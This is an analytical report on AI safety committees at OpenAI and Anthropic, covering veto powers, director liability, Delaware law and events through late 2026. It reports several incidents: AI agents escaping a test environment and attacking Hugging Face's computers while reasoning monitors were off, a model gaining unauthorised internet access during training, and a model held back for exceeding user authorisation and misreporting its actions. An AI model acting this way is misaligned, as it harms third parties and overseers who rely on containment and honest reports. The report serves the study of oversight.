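# Legal vetoes and personal liability for AI safety committees

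## What is an AI safety committee, and what would a veto and personal liability change?

An AI safety committee is a standing body within an AI company or on its board of directors that reviews a model's risks before the company releases or uses it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both have one. Committee members assess, for example, whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, and whether the company's safeguards would prevent that. The committee often reports its conclusions to the chief executive, who decides whether to proceed.

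Two proposals would change this. One would give the committee the power to veto a release, and nobody else in the company, including the chief executive and the rest of the board, could lawfully override that veto. The other would make committee members personally liable for what they approve, so that they, and not only the company, could face damages, fines, a ban from office or criminal punishment. A company or a legislature could adopt either proposal without the other.

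On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to have an independent board committee to oversee internal safety teams and outside auditors and receive their reports. The firm's summary does not mention a power to stop a release. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and the journalist Stokel-Walker reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that its prospectus did not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model.

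### Three kinds of body

People use "safety committee" for bodies with very different standing in the company.

A staff group consists of employees who advise management. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an example. Its recommendations, as described in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, run from approving deployment to asking for more evaluation or stronger protections, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them. The last word belongs to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place, as Stokel-Walker reported. Staff groups know the company well and can get information easily. But Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, pointed out that management or the board can disband an internal body, that its members have little protection if they push for unpopular measures, and that making its decisions legally binding is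 very difficult and perhaps impossible. (Their subject was ethics boards, a wider category, but the point carries over to staff safety groups.)

A board committee consists of directors and, under section 141(c) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, can exercise most of the board's powers, as far as the board's resolution or the company's bylaws allow. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Directors outrank the chief executive, unlike any staff group, but most work part-time and rely on management for information.

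The remaining kind of body sits outside the board and chooses some of its members. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained. If the trustees disliked a planned release, they would ordinarily have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to overrule or replace the chief executive. The trust therefore has strong power over the company's direction but would be slow to stop a launch planned for next week. As an exception, the trust and the board must both approve Anthropic's risk report when the company relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risks other AI systems already pose, as Sharma (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing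 raises a costly question*.

### The ladder of powers

A committee's power over a model can stop at any of five rungs:

1. Receive information. Under OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leaders brief the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases.
2. Advise. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and leadership decides.
3. Ask for a delay. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, used the words "request delays" when he described its powers to O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*.
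4. Require safeguards. The company may go ahead, but only after it has done what the committee demands.
5. Stop a release. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the SSC can do this even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.

The same committee appears on three of these rungs, and the difference between "request" and "require" is large. A company can ignore a request.

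Even a committee that can halt a release does not have a veto if the full board can reverse the halt, dissolve the committee or replace its members with more agreeable ones. Sharma, who works on AI standards, advises companies to write down who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes and who may override it, with the reasons recorded before the release. Following this advice gives a company a clear rule, but the committee has a veto only if the rule allows no one to override the pause.

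A company can also make an outside body's decisions binding by contract. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company's decisions on what stays up on Facebook and Instagram. But Schuett and colleagues observed that an outside board cannot physically make the company comply, and that the worst legal result of defiance is liability for breach of contract. A company that expects to earn billions from a model may be willing to accept that liability.

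Each rung can also apply at different stages of a model's development and deployment. During training, a committee could demand tighter security or halt the run. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* committed the company to safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" capability threshold, regardless of release plans. For models at the lower "High" threshold, the safeguards only had to be in place before deployment.

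The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff and systems use the model. A power that covers only releases does not apply at this stage, although the model can already do harm, for instance by breaking into a computer system without permission. Most veto proposals focus on the release itself. After release, a committee might still order the company to withdraw a model. By then there is better evidence of harm, but customers have built products on the model, and if the company has published the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), it cannot get them back.

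### Who runs a Delaware company, and who pays when it goes wrong

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law determines who can make which decisions. Shareholders elect the directors. The board manages the company or directs those who do, and it hires and fires the chief executive. However, Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate statute lets a company's charter, its founding document, give some of the board's powers to someone else. Any veto meant to bind the board needs a legal basis like this.

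Directors owe the company fiduciary duties, the obligations of people who look after something on behalf of others. The State of Delaware's guide for lay readers, *The Delaware Way*, describes two of them. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves. It includes the oversight duty, which requires a good-faith effort to monitor central risks. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. A director breaches the duty of care only through gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful person would have done.

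Both companies are also public benefit corporations. Directors of such a company must ordinarily balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's directors follow that rule, but OpenAI's charter is stricter on safety and security. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission on those questions, not shareholders' financial interests. Both rules legally allow directors to turn down a profitable release, but neither specifies when they should.

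Personal liability can take four forms. An individual may owe damages to the company for a breach of fiduciary duty, usually after shareholders sue in the company's name (a derivative suit). An individual may also owe damages to victims, such as people injured in an attack that a model made possible, though the company can normally pay more. A regulator may seek a fine or a ban on serving as a director or officer. A prosecutor may bring criminal charges, which can lead to prison.

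Three protections soften most of this:

- Exculpation is a charter provision that frees directors from paying damages for careless decisions. It cannot cover disloyalty.
- Indemnification is the company's payment of an individual's legal bills. For someone who acted in good faith it can extend to settlements, judgments and fines in suits by outsiders, but in a suit brought in the company's name it covers little more than the costs of the defence.
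- Directors' and officers' insurance can fill that gap, because Delaware lets a company buy cover even for liabilities that it could not itself indemnify.

A director on a safety committee might skim a staff report, believe it and approve a model that then causes a disaster. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. If a court still found gross negligence, exculpation would remove the damages owed to the company, and insurance would probably pay for much of the rest. A law that only declared committee members "liable" might therefore change very little. To have an effect, it would have to remove some of these protections or impose penalties that no one else can bear for the member, such as a ban from office or a prison sentence.

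### The case for and against each proposal

Commercial pressure is the main argument for a veto. Sharma describes a launch for which the company has promised delivery to customers and reserved computing capacity. The safety team wants more tests, the sales team wants the release, and the chief financial officer expects a revenue shortfall that quarter. If the people who decide have targets that depend on the launch, a committee that can only advise will tend to lose when the stakes are highest. A veto takes the decision away from them. It also gives outsiders a firmer reason to believe the company's promises about safety.

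However, a committee can wrongly block a useful product, which may let a less careful rival take the market. Schuett and colleagues also raised the concerns that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the committee to catch mistakes, and that a committee with substantial powers needs someone to oversee it.

A legal power also may not hold if staff and investors oppose its use. OpenAI's board had the undisputed right to dismiss Altman and used it on November 17, 2023. Four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to safety concerns, so the episode is poor evidence about safety decisions in particular, but better evidence that a board can have the legal right to make a decision and still be forced to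 reverse it.

The argument for personal liability is that people who approve a model may share in the company's gains through salaries and stock, while much of the harm from a bad decision would fall on people outside the company, possibly more of them than it could compensate. Putting the approvers' own money or careers at stake would give them a reason to review the safety report more carefully.

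Delaware permits exculpation on the reasoning that shareholders would not want directors to be afraid of making honest but risky decisions. That argument is reasonable for shareholders, who chose to invest and can spread their money over many companies, but it is much weaker for members of the public who never agreed to the risk. The more serious worry about liability is that frightened committee members may refuse too much or put less in writing, and that the best candidates may decline the job.

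### Four combinations

Because the proposals are separate, there are four possible arrangements, and each has a working example.

| | Members not personally liable | Members personally liable |
|---|---|---|
| **No veto** | A purely advisory ethics board | A company director without a release veto |
| **Veto** | A research ethics board, whose members seldom pay anything themselves | The person who certifies drug batches in Europe |

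An advisory ethics board is cheap and quick to set up, and it leaves one identifiable person, the chief executive, responsible for the decision. But the company may ignore it. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board of eleven. In 2022 nine of them resigned publicly, the strongest action available to them, after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first.

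A research ethics board reviews studies on human subjects, and its refusal is binding even when the researchers and their university want to proceed. Members do not risk their savings on each decision, so institutions can find people willing to serve. But members also lose little if they block a valuable study or approve a dangerous one.

An ordinary company director has only one vote among several but still owes fiduciary duties. This gives everyone on the board a reason to keep watch without letting any one person halt the company. However, a director may be sued over a release that the chief executive approved without asking the board. Delaware's protections make it unlikely that the director would pay, which reassures the director but also means that the threat of a suit does little to make anyone more attentive.

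In the European Union, a manufacturer cannot sell a batch of medicine until a named expert, the Qualified Person, has certified it. The same person therefore has the power to block a sale and is personally answerable for the certificate. This could lead to excessive caution, because if the law punishes bad approvals but never bad refusals, refusing is always the safer choice for the person who signs. A Qualified Person can judge a batch against a written specification, but AI developers have no comparable agreed standard for a safe model, so a committee member in the same position would have much less to base a decision on.

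## How does OpenAI's committee work, and has it stopped anything?

On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has more power over a release than any other body described so far. It dates only from 2024, and OpenAI's earlier safety reviews of its models went wrong at least twice. A stronger committee would not necessarily have prevented those failures.

### The Deployment Safety Board

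The earlier reviewer was the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and its main partner and investor, Microsoft. Major models had to go through it before release. Much of the evidence about it comes from *Musk v. Altman*, in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk challenged the company's turn towards profit. Three former insiders gave evidence for the 2026 trial: Mira Murati, chief technology officer in 2023; Tasha McCauley, a director until November 2023; and Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety. Press accounts tend to merge two quite different episodes.

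In late 2022 OpenAI's partner Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4, came about a year later. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department did not think the model needed to go to the Deployment Safety Board. She checked with the company's senior lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's. By her account, the problem was a wrong statement about whether the model needed the board's review, not a release without review.

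Microsoft's test bypassed the reviewers, and the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was about whether they had a say, so in neither case had they rejected a model and been overruled. An absolute veto would have the same weakness unless the company also settled which models must go to the committee, who decides doubtful cases, and whether the rule binds partners.

### November 2023

Four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit voted to dismiss Altman. They said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no examples.

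Altman's supporters had more leverage than the directors did, and he was back within four days. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 employees threatened to leave, according to The Japan Times' *OpenAI researchers spoke of risky discovery before CEO ouster* (2023). Those employees were nearly the whole staff, and many also had money at stake because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors could not make them stay and would have had little left to govern without them.

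How much safety contributed is uncertain. Two unnamed sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Japan Times, that researchers had written to the directors about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The sources said the letter was one of several grievances, which also included worries about selling advances before anyone understood the consequences. Reuters could not see the letter, and the later review pointed to a different cause.

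A staff walkout over a vetoed release seems less likely than in 2023, because employees would keep their chief executive and the product would still ship, either later or with more safeguards. But if a committee blocked a model on which the company's valuation depended, it would face the same staff, who could still leave to work elsewhere. It would also have to explain its decision better than the 2023 directors, who never gave the staff a reason anyone could evaluate.

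### From advice to a power to delay

The reconstituted board created the SSC on May 28, 2024. OpenAI (2024) announced that the committee would make recommendations to the full board and that its first members were Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safety processes. Fortune (2024) noted that Altman's seat could attract scrutiny, given recent criticism of the company's priorities. Altman, the chief executive, was helping to write advice about his own decisions and would then receive it as a member of the full board.

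That arrangement lasted less than four months. In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The Decoder described the new version as an independent oversight body that could delay a release until its safety concerns were addressed. OpenAI (2025) repeated that description in a paper for the Paris AI summit. The committee also reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model OpenAI released that month. OpenAI promised the committee regular reports on later models, including the results of monitoring after release.

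The phrase "until safety concerns are resolved" leaves unclear who decides when a concern is resolved. If the committee decides, it can delay a model forever, which amounts to stopping it. If management decides, the committee can delay the model only until management considers the concern resolved. The nonprofit's board gave the committee its authority in a resolution passed by written consent on September 15, 2024. That resolution may specify who decides, but OpenAI has not published it.

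### The 2025 memorandum, clause by clause

The committee's powers became a public matter in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, each obtained commitments in return for not objecting. The California Attorney General's memorandum is the fuller public text, and several of its paragraphs concern the committee.

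Paragraph 8 of the memorandum says directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. They may not consider shareholders' money or "any other interest", so they could not justify a risky release by citing, for example, a large customer's needs. The rule also covers what SSC members decide in that role. It is hard to tell which decisions the rule covers, because delaying a launch is both a safety decision and a commercial one, and the memorandum does not define the boundary between them.

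Paragraph 9 keeps the SSC on the nonprofit's board and requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company. The contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could be stronger than a power to halt, because the company would need the committee's approval before releasing a model. If the committee could only halt releases, a model would go out by default whenever the committee was too busy or badly informed to act. However, the memorandum ties the right to "current practice" before the restructuring, and outsiders cannot check what that practice was. OpenAI had to send the contract to the attorney general but did not have to publish it.

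The same paragraph gives the committee oversight of "model development and deployment", so its remit includes training and testing, at least for review.

Under paragraph 10, the SSC's chair sits on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the company's. He can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings as an observer, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they see. The other members may sit on both boards.

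Paragraph 11 contains the committee's power to require safeguards, up to halting a release that the risk thresholds would allow. It also obliges the nonprofit to notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, but it does not by itself let the attorney general forbid the change. The nonprofit's board could therefore narrow the committee's powers, and no clause stops it from reversing a particular halt. The committee's decisions appear to bind the chief executive and the company's board, but the memorandum does not establish a full veto, because the nonprofit's board may still be able to undo them. Altman and most of the company's other directors also sit on the nonprofit's board. In that role they would have duties to the charity's mission, with two attorneys general overseeing them, which makes an override harder to defend but does not rule it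 out.

Paragraph 13 requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and the access to research and models that it reasonably needs. The nonprofit's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. Paragraph 14 set a one-year deadline for at least one more "current" director, besides the SSC's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Paragraph 21 requires annual training to remind directors who hold both seats to put the mission first. The company's own chief compliance officer provides the training together with outside lawyers, which is slightly odd because the training is meant to help directors oversee the company.

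Delaware's terms are close to California's. Delaware's attorney general acts for the beneficiaries of the state's charities, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Its summary calls the SSC "a critical decision maker" and lists the same power to halt a release, but it omits the contractual approval right. It also provides for two directors outside the company's board, without requiring the second to be a current director, and for notice of significant governance changes in general.

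In an interview for The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed authority his committee already had. But OpenAI now owed these commitments to two governments and could no longer drop them just by rewriting its own policy.

### How a finding reaches the committee

The SSC does not test models. A warning about a dangerous capability starts with staff, and the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Company leaders decide on its recommendation and brief the SSC. The SSC also has regular contact with the safety and security teams and can ask for more data before its final review.

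So the committee learns about a model largely from the managers whose decision it is supposed to check. Its contact with staff lowers the risk that a manager leaves something out, and its right to ask questions helps if its members know what to ask. But relying on managers is still a weak point in the design, because even a committee with the strongest formal power may never use it if the summary it receives raises no concerns.

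The written rules also do not yet reflect the committee's powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose report came from lawyers and advocates at two groups critical of the restructuring, pointed out in September that OpenAI had not updated its *Preparedness Framework* since April 2025. The framework therefore predated the new corporate structure and did not mention that the SSC could halt a release. OpenAI had said in August that it would revise the framework.

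In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach. Not For Private Gain objected that California can penalize OpenAI only for violating the new framework, which omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibilities and mostly covers models in use outside the company. If that reading is correct, OpenAI could weaken the staff review that informs the SSC without breaching the framework that the state can enforce.

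### Two requests for delay

In November 2025, Kolter would not tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. On May 12, 2026, he testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". In many other cases, he said, it had asked for information before its final review, and the wait had delayed the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

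This is the best evidence that the SSC does something. It came at a trial from the person who would know, and even Not For Private Gain counted it as compliance with the clause on halting releases. Kolter's remark about information may matter more than the two formal requests, because if a model cannot ship until the committee finishes its review, a member who keeps asking questions is already using something close to an approval right.

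But he did not name the models or give the reasons for the delays or their length, all of which affect how much weight the testimony deserves. A week's wait for a missing test result would be routine, whereas a two-month hold on a flagship product with a launch date would show that the committee can delay a release even when doing so seriously hurts the company. The lack of pushback is just as hard to interpret. Management may have accepted the committee's authority, or the committee may never have asked for anything management objected to. Nothing in the testimony indicates that the SSC refused a release outright or won a disagreement.

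### The Hugging Face attack, the pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realise its own models were responsible. It has said the SSC is overseeing its investigation. It is unclear whether the committee knew anything beforehand.

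According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that the tests did not have to stop. After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' written reasoning were not running on these tests.

No release was pending at any of these moments, so a power to halt releases would not have applied. The committee's broader oversight of model development did apply, but a few directors who meet occasionally could not have decided whether to restart one set of tests on a Tuesday in July. They could have set rules in advance, for example that nobody tests hacking ability without monitoring, or that any escape from a test environment must be referred to the SSC before work resumes. Either such rules existed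 and failed, or they did not exist and the committee's oversight of development had little effect.

OpenAI then paused work twice. In August it halted some training and evaluation while it assessed whether its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. On September 20 a model in training exploited a flaw in a network setting and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's own account. The SSC's part in either pause is unclear.

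The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version, is more relevant to the question of a veto because it concerned a release. On September 28 OpenAI said that it was holding the model back. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and on reporting honestly what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between these standards and the model's improved persistence on hard tasks. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, also attributed the concerns to the company's researchers. Neither report mentions the SSC.

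OpenAI did stop a model, but the public evidence suggests that management stopped it, not the committee. A veto matters when management wants to release a model and the committee does not, which does not seem to have happened here. The committee may still have had some influence, because managers who expect a refusal have a reason to withdraw a model first. OpenAI also had unusually little to lose by being cautious that week. As Beaumont noted, there was a wider push in the industry to slow down, and technology executives were to meet President Trump the next day. The decision is decent evidence that OpenAI's staff can win an argument about safety, but it does not show what would happen if they lost one and the SSC took their side.

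### The critics' complaints

Not For Private Gain worries mainly that the SSC lacks the capacity to oversee the company. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them with oversight, although it had hired people to give away money. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. The remark is awkward because the nonprofit is supposed to oversee the company, though he was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to describe oversight.

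The complaint has limits, because there may be staff who haven't been publicly announced, and company employees can prepare material for the committee. The memorandum lets the nonprofit's board decide what resources it reasonably needs, so the board would be partly responsible for a shortage.

In September 2026 Kolter was still the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards that summer, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The nonprofit itself has a financial interest in growth. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) noted that the nonprofit owned 26% of the company and would receive extra shares if the share value rose at least tenfold within 15 years. A committee of that nonprofit might lean towards speed without anyone intending it. Paragraph 8 forbids directors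 to consider shareholders' money in a safety decision, but outsiders see only the decision and can't check what the directors considered.

I find the complaint about scope the most serious for anyone who wants to know whether the SSC has a veto, 

because nobody outside OpenAI and the attorneys general's offices can say what the power covers. OpenAI has not explained how it interprets "safety and security", and both the contract and the 2024 resolution remain unpublished. The approval right might cover every major training run, or only the launch of new flagship models. Not For Private Gain suggested a simple remedy, which is for OpenAI to publish the wording.

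OpenAI has since taken a step to reduce the overlap. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC, and he will attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) until 2021 and later worked on model testing for the US government. That experience lets him question technical briefings in a way that most directors cannot.

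His appointment appears to give OpenAI the second separate director it was required to have by late October 2026. The appointment clearly fits Delaware's wording. It may not fit California's, because "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, which would exclude a newcomer. The Foundation linked the appointment to its 2025 commitments in general but did not say that it fulfilled this one.

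The memorandum also requires the company to report publicly, at least once a year, on its progress towards the mission. By September 2026 it had not yet published the first report. Not For Private Gain asked for that report to cover when and how the SSC had used its powers, and what it had known before the Hugging Face attack.

### The dismissed researchers' letter

A committee that gets its information from staff depends on their willingness to speak. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On October 8 they published a letter to OpenAI's directors, the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group, among others.

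The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor what models are doing, and to let its researchers talk openly with colleagues elsewhere. The fired researchers feared that their dismissal had frightened former colleagues into silence. They said they had acted within the company's norms, and that their contacts with outsiders had taken place in discussion with directors and senior executives, as reported in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. On social media, Balesni called the stated reason a pretext.

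OpenAI denied that the dismissals were connected to safety concerns. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, including a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It added that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it agreed with the letter on monitoring. In November it signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR, a nonprofit that Balesni had feared OpenAI would cut off.

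The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not published its investigation, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own account. The effect on other staff matters for the SSC even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over how they handled information may hesitate to take a concern to a director. A clear rule that any employee may bring safety information to the committee without going through a manager would reduce that hesitation, with little downside.

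The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts* reports that the researchers also claimed in their letter that nearly 400 employees had signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown. Staff pressure defeated the board in 2023, but a good part of the staff might support a committee that halted a model in 2026.

### The November lawsuit and OpenAI's account

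On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office had negotiated the memorandum a year earlier. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and misled the public about its safeguards. He wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up profits, as Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. No court has yet tested the allegations.

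California is suing both the company and the Foundation, the charity whose committee oversees safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. If the case goes far enough for the state to obtain internal records, they could show what the SSC knew about the tests, and when.

Two days later OpenAI published its own account of how it manages risk, from training to release. According to IT之家's summary, the company has cut its training environments off from the live internet and added layers of isolation. It is also introducing "safety cases", structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model behaves as intended. OpenAI accepts that these will slow releases. They could help the SSC a good deal, because the committee can look for the weakest step in a written argument, while a general briefing gives it much less to test.

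OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the team running the experiment did not build in its own off switch. Part-time directors cannot act that quickly, so the decision during an incident falls to whoever is on duty. The SSC would have to decide beforehand when staff must use the Control Room and who may allow the work to restart.

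## What do other AI companies and the law require?

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model. Stokel-Walker reported that the company's share prospectus didn't specify who decides. But under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, the two make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that depend on it. The board of directors normally hears about the decision afterwards. On paper, that gives Anthropic's directors a later and weaker part in a release than OpenAI's SSC has.

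### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic bases the decision on a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months to set out the dangers of its current models. The company's experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer then receive the report and the criticism. Once they approve the report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, together with their decision and the internal feedback.

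The officer has a lot of power for an employee. Under Anthropic's policy, the officer approves relevant decisions on development and deployment, checks major contracts against the policy, receives complaints about breaches and interprets unclear parts of the policy. Since the policy names two decision-makers, the officer could perhaps block a release by withholding approval. But the policy has no rule for disagreements between them, and it gives the officer no fixed term or protection from dismissal. If the chief executive can replace an officer who refuses, the officer does not have a veto.

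Anthropic also doesn't publish a Risk Report with each release. If, between reports, it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The policy doesn't describe any board or trust approval for this analysis, so for many releases the officer's approval is the only specific check.

The rules for internal deployment are somewhat different. When Anthropic determines that a model its own staff are using poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on a review process before internal deployment, but outsiders may learn of such a model only after it has been in use inside the company for weeks.

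The board has a two-member safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. A Reuters article on the October prospectus, carried by KSL, names them but does not mention any particular powers for the committee. The Responsible Scaling Policy refers only to the full board and the trust, not to the committee. A charter or board resolution could still give the committee considerable authority under Delaware law, but the policy does not require the committee's consent before a release.

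### What the trust and the founders control

The trust elects its majority of the directors through Class T, a special class of stock that carries no right to profits. The trust's chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader. Other trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety first among the fields trustees come from, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter, thezvi, that the trust still looked like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

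The trust has also gained some influence over risk assessment. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, and promised it regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's closest thing to a veto is the approval that Sharma noted. If Anthropic wanted to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and a major reason was that rivals' models already gave similar help, both the board and the trust would have to approve the Risk Report. Under the company's own policy, either could block the release by refusing.

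The policy has two weak points. It does not specify who judges whether the comparison with rivals plays "a major role", and the people who prepare the case for release could base it mainly on other arguments. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust, even if the trust disagrees. The trust could then respond only by replacing the directors it elects.

The seven co-founders hold the other large block of power. They decide by majority vote how to vote a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The share can help elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, but not those it does, so the founders can't use it to outvote the trust on who forms the board's majority.

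On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's founders may also be able to overrule the trust if they act together with employees, who hold their own class of stock with votes on special matters. Anthropic's staff would then have votes as well as the threat to leave, which was the only leverage OpenAI's staff had in 2023.

Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq rules also exempt the company from having an independent nominating committee. Its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, will sit on that committee. At many companies, the nominating committee also recommends who serves on the board's other committees. If Anthropic follows that practice, a senior executive will have a say in who sits on the safety and risk committee.

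So none of these bodies has a veto in the strict sense. The full board comes closest, since it can overrule the chief executive on anything, but it has no duty to vote on a release.

### Outside review and the question of who classifies a model

METR reviewed part of the August Risk Report with access to a private version and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models were low, and found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material mattered to its findings.

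METR's assessment was a serious check, and it produced a disagreement that the public can read. But it could not have stopped anything, because it covered models that existed on July 15 and was published on November 5.

The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if progress reaches double its earlier rate and automation is probably the cause. On November 10, the company amended its prospectus to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Zinner pointed out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that both can be true, since one judgment is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

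Several of the policy's strictest duties, including outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions, apply only to "highly capable" models, those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. The company therefore decides when these duties begin. That decision can be subjective. In February, Anthropic admitted that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like". A veto that covered only "highly capable" models would let the company decide when the veto applied, which is the weakness that the GPT-4 Turbo dispute exposed at OpenAI.

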